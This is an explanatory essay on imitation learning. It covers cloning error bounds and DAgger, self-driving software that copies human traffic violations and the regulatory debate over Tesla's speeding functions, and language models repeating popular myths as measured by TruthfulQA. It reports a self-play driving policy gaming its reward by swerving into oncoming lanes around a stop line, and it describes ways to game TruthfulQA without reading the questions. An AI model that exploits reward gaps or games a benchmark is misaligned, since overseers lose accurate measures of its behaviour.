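Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Let $\epsilon$ be the average probability per step that the learner acts differently from the expert, measured in situations the expert meets. Each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean being off the road, and $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps. Then

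$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

If $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost can reach $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$. This worst case occurs when all the copying error falls on the first step. An average error of 0.001 over 100 steps then means a 10% chance of a mistake on that step. If the mistake leaves the car off the road for all 100 steps, the expected cost is $0.1 \times 100 = 10$. If the errors were spread evenly over the run, the expected cost would be about 5.

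Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". After some ordinary cloning, the learner drives, and the expert records the right action for each situation the learner gets into. The designer adds these corrections to the data, retrains the learner and repeats the process. The aim is a policy with a low error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations that it reaches itself. Such a policy satisfies

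$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $u = 1$, the extra cost in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. But if the car has driven off a cliff, the expert can't recover either. In that case $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound goes back up to 10.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game, on a track floating in space that the kart could fall off. When the learner trained only on a person's own laps, more laps didn't reduce its falls, because the laps were all very similar and it couldn't learn from them how to recover. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training, each with one lap of new data. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a clone trained without DAgger often got stuck against obstacles. Its expert, a planning program, always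 jumped well before reaching them, so it had never demonstrated how to get unstuck.

Both bounds add to the expert's own cost. If the expert's driving has a cost of 5 over the 100 steps, the bound is 15 for plain cloning and 5.1 with DAgger, and even a perfect copy has a cost of 5. An expert who always rolls through stop signs will tell the learner to do the same when asked.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* later showed that plain cloning with the cross-entropy loss can add far fewer mistakes than the older bound suggests. It bounds the chance that the learner departs from the expert at any point in a run, rather than counting errors step by step. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and one network makes all the decisions, that chance doesn't have to grow with the length of the run, $T$. The bound on added mistakes then grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$,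 and DAgger can't improve on this without further assumptions. For experts who act partly at random, growth with $T^2$ can be unavoidable. This guarantee, too, covers only how far the learner departs from the expert.

The result also requires the learner to match the expert's actions exactly, which is possible for chess moves but not for steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that copying errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. An error that grows by 5% per step, for example, is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. This exponential growth can happen even in a system where disturbances normally die away, if both the expert and the learner respond smoothly and without randomness. In a simulation designed to be difficult, every learned policy ended up further off course than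 a policy that did nothing. Committing to several actions at a time reduced the problem, and the theory suggests that more varied demonstrations would too.

### Stop signs

In August 2023 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive in a car running version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving software, which learned from videos of Tesla owners' driving. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs, citing data Tesla had analysed. Musk said Tesla had trained the system specially to obey the signs because regulators insisted. Even so, at one junction the car slowed, rolled over the painted line and carried on.

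The 0.5% figure comes from Tesla and depends heavily on how strictly the company defined a stop. If it is right, a perfect clone sampled at temperature 1 would stop fully at one stop sign in 200, and near temperature zero it would never stop fully.

Newer figures suggest that special training can remove most of this habit. Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's case for exempting its software from some European driver-assistance rules, describes a neural network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans", under the supervision of a driver. In tests on fixed routes in six European cities in 2025, the software handled 2,516 of 2,707 stop signs (92.9%) without the safety driver intervening. Of the 24 kinds of test, only avoiding bus lanes had a lower pass rate.

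The gap between 0.5% and 92.9% probably exaggerates the improvement. The lower figure is the share of people who stopped, and the higher one is the share of tests in which a safety driver saw no need to step in. Some of those safety drivers may have allowed a slow roll.

Tesla, by contrast, asks regulators to let its car exceed the speed limit in some cases to keep up with traffic. In support, it reports that in 98% of 680 moments when the car was speeding, it was going no faster than the median vehicle around it. Tesla is defending this violation on the grounds that other drivers commit it too. Because the sample includes only moments when the car was speeding, it can't show whether the car speeds more or less often than people do.

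The company also compares the software with people driving Teslas themselves. These are its figures for North America, per 1,000 miles:

| | Software, with a supervising driver | People driving manually |
|---|---|---|
| Turn signals, highways | 775 | 724 |
| Turn signals, other roads | 1,659 | 1,668 |
| Hard braking, highways | 0.77 | 1.85 |
| Hard braking, other roads | 3.05 | 16.31 |

Away from highways, the software signals almost exactly as often as people do but brakes hard 81% less often. We would expect this pattern from a learner that copies its demonstrators' usual habits but not their occasional lapses. Tesla also reports between 40% and 69% fewer collisions serious enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint, depending on the type of road.

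These comparisons have serious weaknesses. Drivers choose when to turn the software on, and Tesla couldn't adjust for weather, traffic density or time of day. The supervising driver can also take over before something goes wrong, so the collision figures measure the person and the software together. Comparing violation rates would require knowing how often drivers should have signalled but didn't, and a count of signals doesn't show that.

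### Adding a penalty for crashes

Developers can reduce added mistakes without an expert to correct them by letting the policy practise in simulation and penalising crashes. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, did this at Waymo, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their policy maximises a sum of two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

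The term on the right is ordinary behavioural cloning, averaged over the recorded actions, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the other term, $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward is a penalty that starts when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. Both terms guide the policy where recordings are plentiful, but in unfamiliar situations the reward is its main guide.

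Lu and colleagues counted a ten-second run as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. They also measured how far it got compared with the recorded driver. The table gives results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes:

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
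| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in failures of more than 38%, comes from the hardest scenes, where the failure rate fell from 4.21% to 2.59%. Over all scenes, the combined method was no safer than the better imitation method, and it made less progress. Adding a small reward for progress fixed much of the slowness without a major loss of safety. Reinforcement learning alone produced swerving and abrupt acceleration, so the human data was still useful.

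The recorded drivers seldom crashed, so most of the failures that the reward prevents are probably mistakes the policy added rather than copied. But the reward doesn't cover traffic law. Lu and colleagues note that their policy learns to follow traffic rules through imitation, so it would also pick up any rule-breaking that was common among the drivers.

Tests like this one favour the recorded driver. The distance that driver covered is defined as 100% progress, and the other road users repeat the movements they made around that driver. Replaying the driver's path should therefore cause almost no collisions, however risky the driving was, so a near-perfect human score would be a poor measure of how well people drive. If the learner brakes where the driver didn't, the car behind can't react and may hit it. Of the 40 failures that Lu and colleagues classified for the combined method, 15 were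 collisions caused by such a departure from the recording.

### When the driver sees more than the car

Some actions are right for a person but wrong for the car that copies them. The driver braking for a siren was one example, and *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives another. Suppose a car learns from recordings made in clear weather and then has to drive in fog. The demonstrators drove fast because they could see far ahead. The car should slow down, but no demonstrator did so on that road. Researchers call this difference between what the driver and the car can perceive an imitation gap. DAgger wouldn't help if the expert correcting the car still had a clear view, because they would keep advising it to drive fast.

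Grislain and colleagues first show the problem in a maze. The expert can always see the goal and heads straight for it, while the learner sees only the squares around itself. The learner needs to search for the goal, but no demonstration includes searching, so cloning can't teach it how.

They then restricted what a simulated car could see in scenes recorded from real traffic. They trained one set of policies by cloning alone and another with an added penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. These are the shares of scenes in which each kind of failure occurred:

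| What the car could see | Failure | Cloning | Cloning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | Left the road | 7.78% | 6.69% |
| Everything recorded | Collision | 22.24% | 21.17% |
| Only 4 metres around it | Left the road | 7.18% | 4.28% |
| Only 4 metres around it | Collision | 24.30% | 24.25% |

The penalty helped the car that saw only 4 metres stay on the road but hardly affected its collisions. The evidence that a limited view harms cloning is also mixed. Without the penalty, that car collided more often than the one with the full view but left the road slightly less often. Grislain and colleagues point out that even the full view lacks things a human driver would notice, such as sounds.

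The policies trained with the penalty also drove differently from people. They braked heavily when a vehicle or the edge of the road came into view, whereas the human drivers saw it earlier and slowed down smoothly. Heavy braking suits a car that can't see far ahead, though a passenger might take it for bad driving.

### Learning to drive without human drivers

A policy trained by self-play can't inherit human mistakes, because it never learns from people. Copies of the policy drive around one another in simulation and learn by reinforcement learning. The best-known example is Apple's Gigaflow (2025), which *SHRED* (2026) describes as training a single policy for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists with no demonstrations. Gigaflow's developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks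 in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026). Gigaflow also scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three sets of test routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

Sisask and colleagues trained similar but much smaller policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their map didn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, so they set no penalty for driving over a stop line. In CARLA, the policy often failed to stop where the rules required it. The researchers watched recordings of 117 such violations. In 62%, no other vehicle was there or the car didn't need to interact with one. In another 24%, the car gave way but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

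The policy had therefore learned something close to a rolling stop without ever seeing a person drive. A full stop at an empty junction takes time and has no benefit unless skipping it is penalized, so both people and machines have a reason to skip it. Training without human demonstrations doesn't prevent a violation like this if the reward leaves out the rule. Gigaflow, by contrast, hardly ever broke the stop-sign rule in the same tests.

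Other violations were much less like human driving. The policy lost reward only for crossing the stop line, which covered only its own lane, so at some red lights it moved into the oncoming lane to get around the line. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the rest happened because CARLA applied a different rule to cars that had already crossed the line when the light changed. On the three sets of routes, this policy scored between 17 and 29.

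Even a skilled self-play policy may be hard for people to share a road with. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) that self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions". They reward a policy for reaching its goal safely and also train it to stay close to 30 minutes of human driving, while comparable imitation methods use 2,500 times as much data. After 15 hours of training on one consumer graphics card, the resulting policies coordinated with recordings of people that they hadn't trained on. *SPACeR* (2025) also treats departure from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, but takes its human guidance from a large imitation model.

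Researchers have also used self-play to train policies that drive from camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that a policy trained without human driving paths achieved the best results so far on HUGSIM, a driving benchmark. It nevertheless predicts that the most capable real-world systems will combine self-play with human data, for instance through a KL penalty like those used for language models. Such a policy's success may not always come from playing against copies of itself. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy trained while also controlling up to ten of the cars around it did about as well on average as one trained among recorded and rule-based traffic.

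If 30 minutes of human driving is enough, a policy may need human data mainly to learn conventions, and can learn most of its skill by practising. But recordings don't distinguish conventions from common violations. Training a policy to stay close to human drivers pushes it towards driving on the correct side of the road, as nearly everyone does, but also towards rolling through stop signs, which by Tesla's count nearly everyone does too. The designer still has to decide which habits to penalise.

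## Which human driver a self-driving car should match

Regulators face a similar choice when they decide whether to let a finished car onto the road. Most of them compare the car with a human driver, so how well it must drive depends on which driver they pick.

Suppose nine drivers in ten have one crash per million kilometres, while the tenth, who drinks or texts at the wheel, has eleven. The average is two, so a car that only matched the average would crash twice as often as most drivers. In comments on draft rules for automated driving, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked for a standard stricter than recent accident rates, because automated cars should make the roads safer.

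### The competent and careful driver

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for cars that do all the driving themselves, at least under set conditions. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the rules come in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 binds places that approve cars before sale, such as the European Union and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a common standard that countries such as the United States, Canada and China still have to write into their own law.

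According to Connected Automated Driving, the central principle of the January 2026 draft is that an automated system must not pose an unreasonable risk and must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The adopted rules keep that benchmark and also require the car to comply with traffic law. They set few fixed pass marks and instead require the manufacturer to submit a safety case, which is a documented argument that the car is safe enough, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

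The phrase "competent and careful driver" describes how people ought to drive, so nobody has measured such a driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed guide to the rules that leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the idea. They may compare the car with a reference driver or with a description of how a good driver behaves, and neither approach is presumed to be better. Manufacturers who use data on real drivers have to select and process it appropriately, so they presumably couldn't make their car look good by comparing it with drunk drivers.

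Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objected to this vagueness in comments to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It accepts the hypothetical driver as a general concept but argues that a regulator also needs objective criteria to check whether a car meets the standard. In its survey, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted looser standards.

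Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same driver as its standard. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for the roads to be safer with these cars than without them. A car counts as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low, so it doesn't have to obey every traffic law perfectly.

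The law reform report that preceded the Act also considered requiring a self-driving car to match a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or to be safer than the average driver. The Scottish Law Commission, which helped write the report, records the view that all of these standards were too low. The competent and careful driver standard had the advantage that British courts already use it to define careless driving. A court asks what such a driver would have done, and it's no defence that most people drive just as badly.

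Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, uses a narrower reference driver in its safety research. The company models how quickly someone would react to a hazard if they were never impaired and always watched the road ahead, which no real person does all the time.

These benchmarks all describe a better-than-average driver, but they exclude different faults. Waymo's model excludes lapses of attention, and an attentive driver can still speed. The word "careful" seems to cover deliberate violations too, but it is unclear whether a careful driver would ever exceed the limit. Many of the British drivers who break 30 mph limits probably consider themselves careful.

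The UN rules don't settle this either, because two of their requirements can conflict. According to Consumer Reports, the draft requires a car to follow traffic rules and to avoid unreasonably disrupting traffic flow. If the limit is 80 km/h and everyone else is driving at 90, a car that keeps to 80 obeys the law but may hold up traffic. GlobalAutoRegs reports that under British proposals for the guide, a car may make others adjust their speed in normal situations, such as when it joins a main road or slows for a traffic light. Keeping to the speed limit could reasonably count as normal too, but a regulator will have to decide how much disruption is too much.

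### Tesla's request to keep up with traffic

This argument has already come up in Europe over Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Because a person has to supervise the system at all times, it comes under the driver-assistance rules, not the UN rules for automated driving. Tesla sought exemptions from the driver-assistance rules, including one that would let the car keep up with speeding traffic.

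The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment, with over 1,000 test runs of its own and data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. RDW compared cars using the system with recent Teslas without it, and concluded that it was at least as safe as other driver assistance systems, which is a different benchmark from the competent and careful driver. According to Electrek (2026), RDW notes that the European software "differs substantially" from the American version, so Tesla's North American crash figures may not apply to the European version.

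Tesla's European software had two functions that could take the car over the speed limit. Contextual Max Speed adjusted to the surrounding traffic, and Speed Offset let the driver choose a margin above the limit, which at first could be as much as 50%.

According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026), Tesla offers the offset because the software sometimes misreads the speed limit and would then drive too slowly, and because a car that keeps strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers don't. These are sensible reasons for some margin, but not for one of 50%, which would allow 120 km/h on an 80 km/h road, far more than a car normally needs to keep up with traffic. Traficom acknowledged that the function also makes deliberate speeding possible, and expected that drivers might commonly use it that way because speeding is very common in Finland.

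The Swedish Transport Administration wanted the function removed. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* describes a letter of 30 April in which the administration warned against letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits". The administration argued this could undermine the law and the safety benefits people expect from automation. It recommended that the EU committee on motor vehicles vote against approval if Tesla kept the function.

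Officials in Estonia and Denmark gave more weight to the driver's responsibility. Estonia shared the concern about speeding but approved the system because the driver remains ultimately responsible. Denmark's road authority said drivers must keep to the speed limit themselves.

This answer works better for Speed Offset than for Contextual Max Speed. A driver who sets a 10% margin has chosen to speed, as they might with cruise control. A driver who leaves the car to follow the traffic may speed without deciding to. The argument is weaker still for a taxi, where the passenger isn't driving. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that the American regulator is reviewing a petition about such speeding in a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles.

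Following the traffic also becomes a worse guide as more automated cars do it. When one automated car follows a hundred human drivers, their speed at least reflects a hundred people's judgement of the road. If half the cars are automated, they partly follow one another, and speeding could persist even if the human drivers would happily slow down.

The dispute has since narrowed. In late September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the EU to reject two of the system's speed functions. In October, Germany's transport minister backed fast EU-wide approval, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026). On 3 November, RDW announced that it had approved changes requested by Tesla, including a cut in the maximum margin from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*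 (2026).

On an 80 km/h road, the new margin allows speeds up to 88 km/h, while the old one allowed up to 120. A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car at the old maximum had $1.5^2 = 2.25$ times the energy it would have at the limit, and a car at the new maximum has $1.1^2 = 1.21$ times. The change removes the most dangerous cases, but Sweden's objection in principle still applies, since a car going 10% over the limit is breaking the law.

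The EU committee has met twice without voting, and its third meeting has moved from 1 to 15 December, as Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) describes a vote on that date as only a possibility. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Nearly a dozen countries have already followed the Dutch in approving the system, but they would have to withdraw their approvals if the committee rejected it, according to the Danish authority.

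### Violations that may not come from people

American regulators had already rejected a milder human habit, rolling through stop signs, in early 2022, when Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because they could do it. Tesla had programmed the function and set its conditions, so this was not a network copying its demonstrators. According to Insurance Journal, the function worked only if the driver had chosen a mode called "Assertive", the car was travelling below 5.6 mph, and it had detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.

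Elon Musk said there were no safety issues, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function. NHTSA replied that the law against unsafe defects also covers "intentional design choices that are unsafe". Tesla agreed to disable the function with a software update.

The recall is probably the clearest example of a regulator refusing to accept a common human violation. Few drivers stop fully at stop signs, and Tesla let its cars roll through only under stricter conditions than many people apply. The recall also shows why a regulator can't rely on knowing where a behaviour came from. Tesla programmed the rolling stop in these cars, but a later version of its software that learned from human driving also rolled through a sign, and the self-play policy trained on a map of Tartu learned something similar without human data. An acceptance test for stopping would apply equally to all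 three.

NHTSA opened a new investigation into more serious violations on 7 October 2025. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million Teslas and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction against a red light and hit other vehicles. Other reports describe cars that moved into oncoming lanes or tried to turn the wrong way into a road despite the signs.

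The details suggest that these errors don't come entirely from human training data, although people run red lights too. Some cars came to a complete stop at the red light and then drove on, which would be unusual for a person in a hurry. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Some complaints also said that the car failed to detect the signal correctly or displayed the wrong colour. All this would fit a car that misreads certain traffic lights, which would be a new mistake rather than one copied from human drivers.

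In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Tesla to report for each crash what the software perceived, whether that was accurate, and what it planned to do. The answers could help to settle whether the software was copying human drivers' mistakes. If it took a red light for green, it wasn't copying drivers who knowingly run red lights. If it recognised the red light and went anyway, it might have copied people or made an error of its own, and Tesla would need to check the training data to find out which. By then, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from companies and 4 media reports. The investigation was still at the preliminary stage and now explicitly included railway crossings.

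### The case for assertive driving

Waymo's experience gives a better argument for human-like driving than Tesla's rolling stops do. In 2025 Waymo made its cars what it calls "confidently assertive". In WUKY's public radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, *Wall Street Journal* reporter Katherine Bindley says that earlier Waymos always let the other car go when both reached a four-way stop at the same time. The newer ones are more likely to go first if they arrive first. A senior manager at Waymo told Bindley that cars that are too passive can disrupt traffic.

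This is partly an argument about predictability. Drivers at a four-way stop watch for small signs of who will go next, and a car that hesitates when it has priority misleads them. The driver behind expects it to move, and the driver opposite may start moving just as it does. A car that takes its turn in the usual way is predictable, and it can do this without breaking any traffic law.

Sometimes, though, the rules conflict. A delivery van may block a lane beside a solid line that drivers must not cross, or an ambulance may come up behind a car waiting at a red light. A competent driver might cross the line after checking that the road is clear, while a car that treated every rule as absolute would wait until the van left. In such cases, copying careful drivers could work better than following a list of rules, because nobody can write down every exception in advance.

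Observers have also seen Waymo's cars do things that this does not excuse. Bindley reports that some changed lanes without signalling, which makes a car harder to predict. In San Bruno, California, police stopped one after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Waymo says it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road and did not intend for them to bend any. In December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, which put children at risk to avoid a short delay.

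The timing doesn't prove that the change to more assertive driving caused any of these violations, but the violations do show why "drive more like a person" is a poor instruction for an engineer. Other drivers rely on the convention that whoever arrives first at a junction goes first, but nobody relies on a car to skip its turn signal or pass a school bus. A developer can train for the first behaviour and penalise the others, provided that someone has identified them separately.

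### What crash data would have to show

Crash figures mostly compare automated cars with human drivers. Both strict and human-like cars might do well on that comparison, because cars that never drink or text could be much safer than people whether or not they speed a little. Waymo says that its cars have had 91% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse than human drivers, but the figure doesn't separate the deferential cars from the assertive ones. Tesla's collision rates have the same limitation, because the company compares its system with manual driving, not with the same system held to the speed limit.

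RDW reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That is reassuring about common kinds of failure but not about rare ones. If a certain kind of crash never happens in 24 million kilometres, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its true rate, with 95% confidence, at

$$\frac{3}{24 \text{ million km}} = \frac{1}{8 \text{ million km}}$$

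Human drivers have fatal crashes much less often than that, so the Dutch record can't show whether the system is better or worse than people at avoiding fatal crashes.

A direct test would randomly assign cars one of two versions of the same software, one that keeps to the speed limit and one that follows the traffic. Suppose serious crashes happen once every 2 million kilometres. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference between the versions, the test would need about 1,400 crashes in each group, or about 2.8 billion kilometres of driving per group. A test of that size may be feasible, since Tesla says its customers have already driven more than 10.5 billion kilometres with the system worldwide.

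The test would also have to count crashes between other vehicles nearby. The argument for following the traffic is that a slow car makes other people brake and overtake, which might cause crashes that don't involve the automated car. Counting only its own crashes could make strict driving look safer than it is. But a car that keeps to the limit may also slow down the drivers behind it and prevent crashes among them, and a company's own crash reports would miss that effect too.

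Europe now has a rough version of this experiment, because Tesla's maximum margin fell from 50% to 10% in November 2026. But at one serious crash per 2 million kilometres, 24 million kilometres would produce about 12 crashes, far too few to detect a modest effect. Drivers' use of the system, the weather and the rest of the software may also change over the same period. Until someone runs a better comparison, regulators have to decide about speeding based on what they already know about speed and how much they value obedience to the law.

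## Language models and common human misconceptions

A regulator can judge a driving system trained by imitation against traffic law, regardless of whose driving it learned from. For a language model, the corresponding standard is truth, but the people who wrote its training text often wrote things that aren't true. They repeat myths, tell stories and make jokes, and a model trained to predict their text has to give all of these some probability.

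### Why predicting text rewards a popular falsehood

Smashing a mirror leaves broken glass, but people seldom write that down. Much of what they write about smashed mirrors concerns the superstition that breaking one brings seven years of bad luck. Suppose 100 passages in the training text say what happens when a mirror is smashed, and 60 mention bad luck, 25 mention broken glass and 15 say something else. The loss is lowest when the model gives the superstition a probability of 60%, and near temperature zero the model then gives that answer almost every time.

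*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely given the training text, and contrasts it with an arithmetic error. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, when the correct answer is 152,643. The model introduced this mistake itself and would stop making it if it learned multiplication better, but a model that learned the training text better would repeat the mirror superstition more reliably.

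People wrote some of these falsehoods without believing them. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, GPT-3 gave the Three Laws of Robotics as fact, though Isaac Asimov invented them for his stories. Text can therefore contain many more false sentences than its writers have false beliefs.

### What TruthfulQA found in 2021

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. One person with internet access answered 250 of the questions, spending about two minutes on each, and was truthful on 94%. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58%.

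Much of that 58% consisted of evasive answers. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. With a prompt that encouraged falsehood, the same model answered only 12.5% of the questions truthfully.

The finding that attracted most attention was that larger models usually did worse. These are the results for GPT-3 with a standard prompt:

| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
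|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The last column, however, shows that the largest model gave useful true answers slightly more often than the smallest. It gave fewer answers that were true but empty. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

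Lin and colleagues tested whether the models were copying myths or just failing because of odd wording. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, as they do on most tests. Rephrasing the original questions hardly changed the scores.

The choice of questions exaggerated the trend for GPT-3. Lin and colleagues tested questions on the largest version and discarded any that it consistently got right, which left 437. On the other 380 questions, the largest version scored slightly better than the next size down, though still worse than the smallest. But the trend also appeared in GPT-Neo and GPT-J, a separate family of models that was not used to choose the questions.

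Lin and colleagues thought that changing the training objective would help more than making models larger. They extended the trend for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on people's preferences, and estimated that a model with $10^{20}$ parameters would still score only 48% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. They correctly expected faster progress than this trend implied. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025), the benchmark's creators judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance.

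Larger models had also stopped doing worse than smaller ones, even among base models, which have only learned to imitate text. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) describes a critical size below which base models that reason better tend to be less truthful. Above that size, reasoning and truthfulness improve together, and all the leading models are now above it.

### Passing the test without seeing the question

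A high score on TruthfulQA is weaker evidence than it looks. The original multiple-choice version paired one right answer with several wrong ones, some of which were paraphrases of each other. Because only one option was right, a test-taker could rule out equivalent options without knowing the subject. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that simple rules of this kind could in theory score 79.6% with the question hidden.

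The version that replaced this one offers one true answer and one false one. Models' scores on the two versions were closely correlated, which suggests that few models had been exploiting the trick.

The new version can be gamed too. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and number of negations. Without seeing the question, the classifier correctly sorted 68.9% of the answers into true and false. The number of negations was by far the most useful feature, which is natural in a test about myths because the true answer often denies the myth.

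A learner trained on such data may learn what a correction sounds like instead of what is true. Namjoo and colleagues trained truth classifiers on the internal representations of several language models, then tested them on new pairs in which the false answer had the negations and hedges. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, chose the true answer 26.7% of the time. Training on a cleaned set of 476 pairs raised its accuracy to 45.0%, still below the 50% expected by chance.

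Models may also have seen the questions before. *BenchMarker* (2026) detected 47% of TruthfulQA online.

Newer, harder tests of factual accuracy have largely taken over TruthfulQA's role. Even leading models struggle to get most of the questions right on SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers, according to *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and GPT-5 scored 55.8% on the part of a Google benchmark that asks for facts without allowing a web search, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. These tests measure something different from TruthfulQA, because an obscure fact seldom has a popular wrong answer for a model to copy.

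### Three sources of false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) distinguish several reasons why models state falsehoods. One is that base models may repeat errors in their training text. Kalai and colleagues consider this obvious enough to need no formal treatment, and concentrate on why a model would make errors even if its training text had none, and why later training doesn't remove them.

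The argument about error-free text compares writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can act as a judge if we call a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the judge often goes wrong, the writer must too. In simplified form,

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's answers that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's error rate on an even mix of valid and false answers. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false answers available for each question. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model's probabilities deviate from the training text, and ordinary cross-entropy training tends to make it small.

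A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time and $\delta$ is zero, at least $0.2 - 2/364$, or about 19%, of the model's answers are false.

Birthdays are hard to judge because no pattern predicts them. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They build on Alan Turing's method of estimating how much remains unseen from the share of things seen only once.

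The false dates are added mistakes, since nobody wrote them. An earlier version of the theory leaves out inherited mistakes. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this version defines a fact as anything the training documents could contain, so a model that repeats a myth from them does not count as hallucinating.

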